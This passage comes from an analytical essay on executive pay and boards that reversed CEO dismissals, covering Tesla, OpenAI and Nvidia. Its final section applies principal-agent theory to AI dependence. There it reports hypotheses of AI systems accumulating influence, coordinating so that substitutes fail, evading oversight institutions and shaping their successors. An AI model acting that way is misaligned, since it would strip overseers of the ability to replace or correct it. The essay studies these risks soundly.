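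The test is less demanding than it looks. Gabaix and Landier chose the pattern of talent gaps to match the link between size and pay that earlier studies had found, so the one-third is not an independent prediction. The reference company has only one value a year, so the 0.72 rests on about a dozen values. Anything else that rose with the stock market in those years, such as the use of options or tolerance of high pay, could have produced it. The G-Index mainly counts defences against takeovers, so it is a poor measure of whether directors feel beholden to the CEO.

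The formula fits longer records badly. Frydman and Saks (2010), whose data go back to the 1930s, found that executive pay grew very little between the Second World War and the mid-1970s, although companies grew a great deal. *Update on CEO pay* (2007), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, suggests that social conventions, and perhaps the threat of new laws, held pay far below what CEOs were worth until about 1970. If so, the formula fails for that period because those conventions kept the market from setting pay.

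Boards became more independent while pay was rising fastest, so the managerial power view cannot explain the increase by dependent directors alone. Bebchuk and Fried's supporters can answer that outrage over high pay weakened, but that explanation also relies on social conventions. Gabaix and Landier mention Hermalin's suggestion that stricter boards raised pay, because companies had to pay CEOs more to accept a greater chance of being fired.

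High pay at a single company could reflect both power and market value. Gabaix and Landier show that if a few companies overpay because of bad governance, pay can rise everywhere, since the others have to match them to keep their CEOs. A strict board may then pay the going rate, even though weak boards elsewhere have pushed it up.

### Who gains from good news about a CEO

Another way to measure a CEO's power over pay is to see how much pay changes when the board's opinion of the CEO changes. Suppose a strong year convinces the board that its CEO will add $10 million more to next year's profits than it had thought. If the CEO gets a $5 million raise, the CEO and shareholders have split the gain equally.

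*CEO Wage Dynamics* (Taylor 2013) estimates how CEOs and shareholders split gains, using a model in which everyone gradually learns the CEO's ability. If pay rises sharply after high share returns, it could mean either that the CEO takes a large part of each gain or that the returns greatly changed the board's opinion of the CEO. Taylor's 2010 working paper explains how to tell these apart using share price volatility, which falls over a CEO's tenure as investors learn the CEO's ability. Volatility falls more if investors were very unsure at the start, but less if the CEO takes most of any gain, because shareholders then have less at stake.

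In the published paper, the average CEO captures about half of the gain from good news and bears none of the loss from bad news. Taylor concludes that CEOs and shareholders have roughly equal bargaining power. Nguyen and Nielsen estimated a larger CEO share, 65%, from sudden deaths, but under both estimates shareholders keep a substantial part of what a good CEO adds.

Pay that never falls may not be a sign of a weak board, because Taylor found it even at companies with large institutional shareholders, who should be able to resist it. He favours Harris and Holmström's explanation that a guarantee against pay cuts is a form of insurance. A CEO who dislikes risk will accept lower starting pay in exchange for the guarantee, and a company with many shareholders can bear the risk more easily. How much the company saves depends on how much the CEO dislikes risk. Taylor calculates that removing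 the guarantee for a very cautious CEO would raise the cost of five years' pay by 706%, but few real CEOs can value the insurance that much.

This result does not contradict the symmetry that Daniel and colleagues found, because they studied how pay responds to luck and Taylor studied how it responds to news about ability.

If the board cannot cut a CEO's pay, high pay can also make dismissal more attractive. Suppose a CEO seems to earn the company $20 million a year more than a successor would, and her pay rises to $10 million a year more than a successor's. After some bad years, the board thinks she adds only $5 million. She is still the better manager, but replacing her would save the company a net $5 million a year. Whether it should replace her depends on the cost of making the change.

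### Tesla's 2018 award

Tesla's CEO, Elon Musk, has received pay awards far outside the range that either theory normally covers. The Delaware Supreme Court's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2025) sets out the history of the award that led to a seven-year lawsuit.

In January 2018, Tesla's board approved stock options for its CEO, Elon Musk, in twelve portions, each covering 1% of the company's shares. To earn each portion, Musk had to meet one target for Tesla's market value and another for its revenue or profits. The market value targets ran from $100 billion to $650 billion. Shareholders other than Musk and his brother cast 73% of their votes in favour. Tesla had met all the targets needed for the full award by January 2023.

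A shareholder sued over the award in 2018, and Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled against Musk and the directors in 2024. Musk had only 21.9% of the votes, but the court found that he had controlled the decision on his pay. He had sped up and slowed down the process as he wished, and there was no evidence that the board had bargained against him over the size of the award. The directors had not compared the award with pay at similar companies. They argued that no similar company existed, but the judge thought a comparison was more important because the award was so unusual. The court also found that Tesla had misled shareholders about the directors' ties to Musk. It cancelled the award, which O'Connell (2025), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk’s Tesla Compensation Package*, values at around $56 billion when granted.

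Tesla asked shareholders to vote again, this time giving them a copy of the ruling, and a majority of the shares not held by interested parties again supported the award. The special committee that recommended the second vote had one member by then, because the other had left over possible doubts about his independence. The Court of Chancery refused to change its decision.

On 19 December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay award. The court held that cancelling it was the wrong remedy because Musk had already done the work and the shareholder had not shown that both sides could return to their original positions, according to Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Supreme Court Restricts Musk’s Compensation Remedy* (2026). It awarded $1 in damages instead. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) notes that the justices avoided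 deciding whether the award was fair or whether the second vote had made it valid. The ruling therefore leaves the trial court's account of the negotiations in place but does not settle whether Tesla paid too much.

The options were worth about $140 billion when the court restored them, according to Transport Topics' *Musk's 2018 Tesla Pay Plan Reinstated After 7-Year Battle* (2025). Musk exercised them all on 16 June 2026. He now has 286.4 million restricted shares that become fully his in January 2028 if he stays in a leadership role, according to Reuters' *Tesla asks shareholders to re-elect Musk, Denholm and Straubel* (2026).

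### The 2025 award

Tesla shareholders approved a still larger award for Elon Musk in November 2025, with about 75% in favour. According to Jacobs (2025), in *Tesla shareholders approve $1 trillion pay package for Elon Musk*, the award's twelve tranches could raise his stake from about 13% to 25%. The first tranche requires Tesla to reach a market value of $2 trillion, and the last requires $8.5 trillion. Tesla must also meet targets for profits or for products such as robots and driverless taxis.

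Tesla reported Musk's 2025 pay as $158 billion, but he received nothing that year. The Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk’s Tesla compensation totals $158 billion for 2025* (2026) explains that $132 billion of this is the value of the new award if he meets every target. The other $26 billion was an interim award, which he gave up after the court restored the 2018 options.

Musk had earned none of the twelve tranches by October 2026. One target is 10 million active subscriptions to Tesla's driving software, and Tesla had 1.74 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026). In December 2026, shareholders re-elected Musk as a director and approved his 2025 pay in an advisory vote, according to preliminary results reported in MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage*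 (2026).

### How well each view fits Tesla

Gabaix and Landier's formula predicts much lower pay than these figures. Tesla was worth $1.54 trillion at the time of the 2025 vote. If the reference company were worth $57 billion and paid its CEO $15 million a year, Tesla would be 27 times as large, and the formula would predict three times the pay, or $45 million a year and $450 million over ten years. Even if the 2025 award had only a one in ten chance of paying out in full, it would be worth about $13 billion. Gabaix and Landier say that their theory covers average pay and that managerial power is probably more relevant to outliers.

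The trial court's findings about Musk's 2018 pay award are close to what the managerial power view predicts. But Bebchuk and Fried expect hidden pay and weak incentives, whereas nobody disguised this award, and it paid Musk nothing unless Tesla grew. Tesla is also an imperfect test of their view because they wrote about companies without a controlling shareholder, and the trial court found that Musk was a controlling shareholder for this decision.

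Musk's incentives could still reward luck. The market value targets are fixed sums, so a boom that doubled every technology company's share price would help him reach them. The profit and product targets limit this, because a rising stock market does not by itself increase profits or robot sales.

Bargaining power offers a simpler explanation for the 2025 award. Musk had threatened to leave if shareholders rejected it, and many investors see his leadership as essential to Tesla's high valuation, according to *Elon Musk's Tesla Compensation Last Year Surpassed $158 Billion* (Peterson, 2026). If investors expected his departure to cut Tesla's value by 15%, they stood to lose about $230 billion. They could sensibly accept a very expensive award to avoid that loss, particularly one that pays out only if their shares rise.

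However, Musk owned about 13% of the company, so about $30 billion of that loss would have been his own. His stake gave him a strong reason to stay even without a new award, so the directors may have been able to offer much less. The Court of Chancery made a similar point about the 2018 award, noting that Musk's existing shares would already bring him tens of billions of dollars for his work.

The votes show that most shareholders preferred each award to the risk of losing Musk. But shareholders could only accept or reject what the board proposed, so the votes are not evidence that he would have refused a smaller award. The directors could have found out by offering less, but the trial court saw no evidence that they had tried in 2018.

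## Two boards that took their CEO back: OpenAI and Nvidia

OpenAI's board in November 2023 and Nvidia's in November 2026 each parted with a famous CEO and took him back within two weeks. Neither CEO had produced poor results, so the cases are little help in understanding dismissals for poor performance, which most research covers. They are also famous because they are unusual, so they can't be used to estimate how often boards change their minds. But in both cases, the directors learned how much the CEO's supporters could do to oppose the decision only after they had made it.

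### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was a charity that controlled a profit-making company. The charity's directors governed both and chose their own successors, so shareholders could not remove them for firing a CEO the shareholders wanted to keep. The directors' stated duty was to ensure that AI benefits humanity, not to earn money for investors. Microsoft had put a reported $13 billion into the profit-making company but had no vote on the board.

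OpenAI's board had six members: the CEO, Sam Altman; the president, Greg Brockman, who was also chair; the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman. They publicly accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no example. They made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim CEO. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day.

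Talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend, and on Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

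Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. Altman did not get his board seat back at first, and he accepted an investigation.

Microsoft made the staff's threat credible by offering all of them jobs, according to the letter. The staff also had money at stake, since they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Because the letter was public, each employee could see how many others had signed, a reassurance that the silent directors in Warther's model don't have.

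### What the directors had known

The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The investigators found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the dismissal was not caused by concerns about product safety or the company's finances. They concluded that the directors had the right to remove Altman, but that his conduct had not required it. They also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the new directors who oversaw the investigation had been appointed through the deal that brought Altman back.

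In a podcast in May 2024, Toner said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. She said they had kept their plan secret because they expected him to do everything he could to stop them if he found out.

Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. Three other directors had left earlier in 2023. Sutskever had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying to executives and setting them against each other, much of it based on what Murati had told him. He also testified that the board had been inexperienced and had rushed.

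The directors therefore had the votes, but they had no successor the staff would follow and had published no evidence that might have persuaded anyone. This was partly because they had worked in secret. Directors who expect the CEO to fight back have to prepare quietly, and it is hard to win over staff and investors or test a successor without the CEO hearing about it.

### Eleven days at Nvidia

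Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, in 1993 and had run it ever since. *Nvidia's board was right to bring back Jensen Huang* (Fried, 2026) traces the crisis to a New York Times report of 29 October 2026 that linked him to a former executive of Megaspeed. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and its affiliates had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US officials suspect the former executive of ties to Chinese intelligence, and the government is investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* notes that China denies the allegations about her and that nobody has publicly proven them. Whether or not the espionage claims are true, Huang had an undisclosed relationship with an executive at a customer, a conflict of interest that the board needed to know about.

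The board announced an independent investigation on 8 November and accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November. Nvidia gave no reason in its SEC filing the next day, according to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026). The chief financial officer, Colette Kress, became interim CEO, and Harvey Jones became the board's first chair.

On 17 November, Huang wrote on X that he would return if the directors wanted him. Hours later, Jones told analysts that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO" (Hanson, 2026, *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*). Jones now gave a reason, saying that Huang had disclosed personal behaviour inconsistent with the code of conduct. The board had also hired a search firm, according to Mint's *Hours after Huang offers to return, Nvidia chair says no plan*. Nvidia reported the same day that quarterly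 revenue had risen 103% in a year to a record $115.8 billion.

The directors voted unanimously to reinstate Huang on 22 November, according to Observer, and Nvidia announced it the next morning. The company said that the board had met Huang several times and was satisfied with his candour, and that input from senior US officials had convinced the board that he posed no national security risk. No director left, and Jones stayed on as chair. The investigation continued, and the company began looking for a chief compliance officer. The board had also recently set up a committee of independent directors to oversee national security and export controls.

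A study that identifies turnover by comparing who is CEO at the end of each financial year would miss this episode, because Huang would appear as CEO in both years.

### Directors from 1993 and no successor

Three of the directors who dismissed Huang joined the board in 1993, the year he became CEO, and a fourth joined in 1997. The Straits Times' *The Nvidia board members who reinstated Jensen Huang* lists ten directors besides Huang, all of whom joined in or after his first year. Co-option on this board is therefore about as high as it can be. But the measure is crude here, because two of the directors from 1993 were early investors with their own money to protect. Another director, Stephen Neal, is senior counsel at Nvidia's long-time law firm, and researchers call directors with this kind of tie grey.

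These directors accepted Huang's resignation within two weeks of the first report, although studies of co-option suggest that such a board would be very lenient. Their long association with him may have made it easier to take him back, but nothing they have published shows whether it did.

The lack of a successor weakened the directors' position more visibly. Linda Ford, who heads a professional body for governance specialists, says in *Incompetent or pragmatic?* (Forlini and Kahn, 2026) that the board had failed to develop a succession plan before the crisis. Huang had as many as 60 direct reports, which may have suited the business but left no obvious deputy whom the directors could have watched running most of the company. They had someone to put in charge the next morning, but no permanent replacement to compare with Huang when the pressure grew.

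Some of the pressure came from an open letter calling for his return, which drew more than 200,000 signatures. About 10,000 were from people who said they worked at Nvidia. Even if they all did, they made up less than a third of the company's roughly 36,000 employees in early 2025. The signers were also only appealing for his return, whereas OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave and had jobs waiting for them.

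President Trump, whose administration grants the export licences Nvidia needs, put much more direct pressure on the board. Three days before the announcement, he publicly urged Nvidia to rehire Huang, according to IndustryWeek's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. He said afterwards that he had dialled into a board meeting to argue for it.

### New information or political pressure

Fried, the law professor who developed the managerial power view of CEO pay with Lucian Bebchuk, defends the board. He thinks the directors let Huang go because they feared that keeping him would lead Washington to act against the company. Trump then assured them that Huang was not a security risk, and they changed their minds. Fried's evidence is that they took Huang back promptly even though his personal conduct had not changed. He adds that company policies exist to protect shareholders, so a pay cut and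 a reprimand would be enough.

A simple rule captures the argument. Let H be what the company would lose by replacing the CEO, K the cost of government action against it, and p the extra chance of such action if the CEO stays. A board that cares only about shareholders should keep the CEO if

p × K < H

Suppose H is $300 billion and K is $1 trillion. If the news reports raise p to 50%, keeping Huang has an expected cost of $500 billion, which is more than H, so the board should remove him. If the president's assurance then lowers p to 10%, the expected cost falls to $100 billion, which is less than H, so the board should bring him back. Both decisions can be right, even if they are only days apart.

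But the government largely controls p. If officials can raise or lower the risk at will, a board that follows this rule will choose the CEO the officials prefer, unless the alternative is much better. Here, new information is hard to distinguish from political pressure. Nada Kakabadse, a governance professor, made a similar point in The Straits Times' *Nvidia board’s Jensen Huang reversal raises doubts about independence, critics say*, arguing that the government that grants Nvidia's export licences now in effect vouches for its CEO, and that a later administration could withdraw that support.

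According to NPR's *Nvidia's board of directors brings Jensen Huang back as CEO* (2026), Trump said the government had no reason to think Huang's return posed a security risk and the attorney general had no evidence of unlawful conduct by him. That assurance does not bind Congress or the states. California's attorney general had served Nvidia with a subpoena on 19 November and said after the reinstatement that his questions remained open. Nvidia has not named the officials it consulted or disclosed what they said, so outsiders cannot judge how much the directors learned.

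Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, who helps manage pension funds that own about five million Nvidia shares, said the directors had "proven they're not independent". Bebchuk saw no sign that the board had secured the support of its largest shareholders, and he warned that Huang's past actions could still draw the company into costly investigations.

Fried answers that the directors made the right decision for shareholders even if they gave in to pressure. He judges them by the result of this one choice, while Levine cares whether they could refuse next time. Both could be right, but Fried's explanation also implies that Jones gave investors an incomplete reason on 17 November, when he mentioned only Huang's personal behaviour.

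The board's early judgment of Huang's candour is harder to defend, because its own investigation was still open. The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators* reports that Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he had not volunteered information about his affairs to the directors. His relationship with the Megaspeed executive had lasted from late 2024 to early 2026, and he had also had an affair with a senior Nvidia executive. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* adds that Nvidia's general counsel told him in 2025 that the company had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. His private interest therefore overlapped with a company decision about a customer.

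The general counsel testified separately to two House committees on 2 December. Lawmakers said afterwards that he had contradicted Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The directors may have heard everything relevant from Huang before they voted, but if they had not, they judged his candour too early.

### What the trillion dollars measured

Nvidia's shares closed 31.5% higher on 23 November, adding nearly $1 trillion to the company's value. Few companies' shares move nearly as much when a CEO dies suddenly. The gain may not be an accurate measure of Huang's worth to shareholders.

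But the announcement contained two kinds of news. Investors learned that Huang would run the company again, and also that the president and the attorney general did not regard him as a threat. Let π be the chance of his return that investors had already allowed for, and L the fall in the expected cost of political and legal trouble. Then

rise in value = (1 − π) × H + L

Suppose investors had thought Huang's return 40% likely after Trump's public appeal. If L was zero, a rise of $1 trillion implies that H was about $1.7 trillion. If L was $400 billion, H was $1 trillion, and if L was $700 billion, H was only $500 billion. The rise in the share price is consistent with all three. Some of L may also have been relief that the board had not defied the president, which has nothing to do with how well Huang manages the company.

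An event study adjusts for movements in the wider market, which is difficult here. *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, stock jumps 30% premarket* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100 index was up 7.2% before trading opened that morning. If Nvidia made up a tenth of the index, its 31% jump accounted for about 3.1 of those 7.2 points. Many of the other companies in the index sell to Nvidia or buy from it, so they may have risen on the same news. Subtracting the whole index return would therefore remove some of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

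Fried writes that Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in the earlier fall, between the eve of the New York Times report and Huang's departure, and treats this as the cost of letting him go. But investors were also reacting to the scandal and to the prospect of tighter export controls. On the morning Nvidia announced the resignation, its shares were down nearly 12%, and they had fallen by as much as 19% since the previous Friday. Part of the loss therefore came before anyone outside the company knew he was leaving.

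While Huang was away, the Commerce Department also announced a rule on 16 November to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia's chips, and investors sold AI shares the next day, before Nvidia published its strong results, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia board will not reinstate Jensen Huang as chief*. Huang's return did not fully restore Nvidia's value, which Fried puts at about $3.8 trillion in early December, compared with almost $6 trillion in October.

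### Removals that lasted

Other boards have parted with successful CEOs over their conduct and not taken them back. Travis Kalanick resigned from the ride-hailing company Uber in June 2017, after complaints of sexual harassment at the company and several other scandals. Five large investors with about 40% of the votes had demanded his resignation. He had shares with extra votes and the right to fill three board seats, but he could not run the company without investors' support. Uber had no successor ready, so a group of executives ran it for about two months until Dara Khosrowshahi arrived from the travel company Expedia.

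McDonald's dismissed Steve Easterbrook in November 2019 for breaking company policy by having a consensual relationship with an employee. The share price had roughly doubled since he became CEO in 2015. The board named Chris Kempczinski, the head of the US business, as his permanent successor in the same announcement.

| Company | Successor | Staff | Investors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Two interim CEOs in three days | More than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave | Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and the staff | Returned within five days |
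| Nvidia, 2026 | Interim CEO, search begun | About 10,000 self-described employees asked for his return | Shares down nearly 12% in early trading | Reinstated after 11 days |
| Uber, 2017 | None for two months | More than 1,000 asked for his return | Five large investors demanded his exit | Removal lasted |
| McDonald's, 2019 | Permanent successor at once | No comparable campaign | Shares down about 3% the next trading day | Removal lasted |

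Having a successor ready probably helped McDonald's, but Uber managed without one. Perhaps a tenth of Uber's staff signed the petition to bring Kalanick back, and it failed because the people who could finance the company wanted him gone. At OpenAI, the most important investor sided with the CEO. At Nvidia, the share price fell sharply and the president sided with the CEO. Support from those who supply money or permission to operate may therefore matter more than whether the board has a replacement, although four such different cases cannot prove it.

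The McDonald's case also shows the risk of judging a CEO's candour quickly. The board classed Easterbrook's dismissal as "without cause" and let him keep a large severance package. In 2020, after a tip from an employee, the company sued him, alleging that he had concealed relationships with three other employees. He returned cash and shares worth about $105 million in a settlement the following year.

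Removing a CEO can turn out badly for shareholders even if the CEO never returns. Hewlett-Packard replaced Mark Hurd with an outsider, Léo Apotheker, then dismissed Apotheker less than a year later, after its shares had lost more than 40% of their value.

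## Whether people could replace an AI system they have come to rely on

A company can usually stop using an AI system that runs its accounts or customer service, but it may find that doing so would do too much harm, as a board may find when it considers firing its CEO. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, but finds it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. So far, most work on this problem has been argument rather than measurement.

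### Arguments from principal-agent theory

Several writers treat an AI system as an agent and the people who build or use it as its principals. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares giving an AI system a goal to writing a contract with gaps, since nobody can list in advance what should happen in every situation. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on the economics of principal-agent problems and the law of agency.

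In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson used the theory to argue that one prominent fear about AI was exaggerated. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had warned that increasingly capable systems would pursue easily measured goals, such as profit, until people lost any real influence over society's direction. An "agency rent" is what an agent gains because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does. Hanson thinks these rents, and the principal's losses, probably grow roughly in line with the value of the work.

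Suppose an AI system could earn a company $10 million, but the company loses 10% of that to agency problems and keeps $9 million. If a more capable system could earn $20 million, the company would be worse off only if it lost more than 55% of that. Hanson knows of no research that predicts such a jump. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find only modest rents. Hanson also suspects that a twelve-year-old king or queen would do better with cleverer advisers.

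Stuart Armstrong replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that this argument depends on institutions that can detect and punish an agent's abuses, and that people cannot count on such institutions if the agent is a powerful AI system. Readers of his post also argued about child monarchs, some of whom their advisers deposed. Advisers have deposed many adult rulers too, so these examples are weak evidence without a comparison of the rates.

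In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) searched for economic models that resemble the AI case. Even with help from specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that courts will enforce the contract. Small changes in such assumptions can reverse a model's results.

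Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario needs only ordinary rents, which AI systems would accumulate and later use to gain influence. The models do not cover what agents do with their rents. But developers can copy an AI system far more easily than they can train another expert, and competition between copies could keep rents low. Hanson objected that critics can accuse any theory of relying on unproven assumptions. He had claimed only that people who expect AI to be radically different should have to explain why.

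*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) adds that the classic models of delegation assume the principal knows the agent's bias. In the example based on the model by Baldenius and colleagues, the board knows that its CEO wants to overspend by $27 million, but nobody has a comparable figure for an AI system.

The theory therefore does not show whether AI systems will become hard to replace. However, Hanson lists conditions that make agency problems worse, and two of them directly affect replacement. One is that agents are more unusual, since a user of a unique system has no substitute for it. The other is that agents can coordinate more easily. If agents coordinate, a substitute that behaves in the same way as the original offers little protection.

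### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society even if no AI system tries to take it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI systems supply most of these, governments and companies have less reason to look after people. The paper compares such a government to one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its citizens.

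According to the argument, companies that insist on close human oversight may lose out to competitors that give AI systems more authority, and people stop learning a task once they expect AI to take it over. The human alternative therefore gets worse even before the AI system arrives. A CEO might have to sabotage a successor to weaken the alternative in the same way.

Davidson disagrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that even if wages disappear, people will still own companies and other assets, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. The few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would have strong reasons to stop a process that disempowered them, and truthful AI advisers could warn them. He finds the scenario convincing only if AI systems have the wrong goals or a small group of people ends up with the power. He also suggests leaving much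 of the work until later, since people will understand a gradual problem better once it has begun.

Waiting makes sense only if replacement stays feasible. A board that accepts friendlier directors in good years still has them when results worsen, and a company that has let its accountants go cannot quickly rebuild the department. Davidson's point about motives is more persuasive, because the people at the top would have a lot to lose.

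In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual accounts for including only the feedback that makes matters worse. Workers have organised against new technologies, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023. But Jedlička also expects some workers and companies to come to depend on AI for their income and to defend it. People may therefore organise to keep an AI system as well as to remove one.

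### Fewer checks after a good record

In the bargaining model, a board gains less from investigating a CEO who has done well, because the findings are less likely to change its decision. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that has made few visible mistakes. In addition, people who stop checking may lose the ability to do so. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes the benefit to one user of handing work to AI as

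benefit = P(n) / C + r × n

Here n is the level of adoption, P(n) is the quality of the results, C is the effort involved, and r is the gain from using the same tools as everyone else. Quality falls as n rises, because errors spread unnoticed and people become worse at evaluating results.

Suppose a task done by hand scores 90 for quality and takes two hours, for a benefit of 45. An early user of AI gets the same quality in one hour, for a benefit of 90. Once everyone has adopted AI, quality drops to 60 and shared tools add 10, so the benefit is 70. Although the work is much worse, no individual gains by going back to doing it by hand for a benefit of 45. If people are out of practice and need three hours, that benefit falls to at most 30.

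AI systems are easier to check than CEOs in that a company can give two systems the same thousand invoices and compare the results, whereas a board cannot have two people run the company through the same quarter. Users also have a reason to check again whenever the developer releases a new version, since the good record comes from the old version.

Companies may want to use a second AI system to check the first, but *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that a checker trained on the same kind of data is likely to accept the first system's mistakes. Suppose the first system gets 5% of invoices wrong. An independent checker that misses one error in ten would leave errors in 0.5% of invoices, while one trained on similar data that misses six in ten would leave errors in 3%.

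### Systems that help to build their successors

A CEO's influence can grow as the board fills with directors appointed during the CEO's tenure. An AI system may do much of the work of building and testing its replacement, even though it has no seat on a committee.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the second figure, and no outsider has confirmed either figure.

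These figures measure how much work Anthropic delegates to Claude, not how much Claude influences the choice of the next model. A system can write most of the code while people make every important decision about what to build and release. It can also write the code without any preference about the result, whereas a CEO who recommends a friend for the board presumably has one. But if engineers no longer read most of the code that trains and tests a new model, the old model's mistakes could carry over into the new one without anyone intending it.

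Dependence could also make it harder to build an alternative. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) distinguishes reliance on a particular piece of software from reliance on a particular AI model to produce software. A company that relies on the model would have to replace the tool it normally uses to build replacements. Under the paper's test, a company can be independent without doing everything itself, as long as it can assess its alternatives and switch if necessary.

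### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without warning. Many users complained, including some who missed GPT-4o's warm style and some who described losing a companion. Within about a day, Sam Altman said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and they soon did.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that complaints about the first withdrawal had helped it improve the conversational style of newer models. Users protested again, but OpenAI went ahead. Developers who had built products on GPT-4o could keep using it for the time being.

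The 0.1% figure understates how attached people were, because free users could not choose GPT-4o and paying users had to select it themselves. It could also represent many people, since 0.1% of 100 million daily users would be 100,000. Their resistance delayed GPT-4o's withdrawal by about six months but did not prevent it.

The first reversal, when OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, resembles Altman's reinstatement as CEO because the decision-makers underestimated the reaction in both cases. But GPT-4o's users did the bargaining, not the model itself, and they had less leverage than OpenAI's staff in 2023, who could have moved to Microsoft together. OpenAI also gave up little by restoring a model it still had.

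People may find it harder to overcome their attachment to an AI system that stores years of their history. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that a user who leaves such a system has to teach a new one everything again and may also feel a sense of loss. Rules that let people take their data with them would reduce both problems. Business customers may care less about a model's personality, but they could resist its withdrawal more effectively if it threatened their income.

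### Why models are easier to replace than CEOs

AI models lose their lead quickly. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the median model spent about seven weeks at the top of the group's capabilities index, which combines scores from many tests. By comparison, if about 11% of CEOs leave each year, the average CEO lasts about nine years.

The comparison makes AI systems look easier to replace than they are, because a company can go on using a model long after it loses first place to a better one. The seven weeks show that alternatives arrive often, but not how many users switch to them.

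How much a user would lose without an AI system depends on the best alternative. Suppose the system earns a company $1 million a week more than the next-best one would, an equally good one appears after seven weeks, and switching to it costs $3 million. Losing the original system would then cost the company about $10 million. If instead no other AI system could do the work, and the company lost $5 million a week for the 18 months it took to rebuild a human team, the cost would be $390 million.

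Researchers disagree about how hard it is to switch AI providers. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that companies that write their own software with AI can change AI provider more easily than ordinary business software, because several providers offer similar models and the company keeps its code. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that only a few companies can build the largest models, and that a customer that switches may have to retrain and retest its systems, rebuild its procedures and train its staff again. Both can be right, because a company that sends a model plain text and reads the answers can probably switch quickly, whereas one that has adapted its products to one model's quirks cannot.

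AI models lack several of the protections that CEOs have, such as an employment contract, a severance package, shares and a vote on their own removal. A model's developer can keep a copy of it, so a user who regrets a change may be able to reverse it the same day. A company can move 5% of its work to a new model and compare the results before moving the rest, while a CEO has to hand over the whole job at once.

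A model cannot resign to join a competitor, so it lacks the threat that gives a CEO much of their bargaining power. The developer, however, can threaten to raise the price or withdraw the model, and a customer with no alternative will have to accept its terms. For now, dependence on an AI system gives bargaining power mainly to the company that owns it.

### Whether the developer's next model is an alternative

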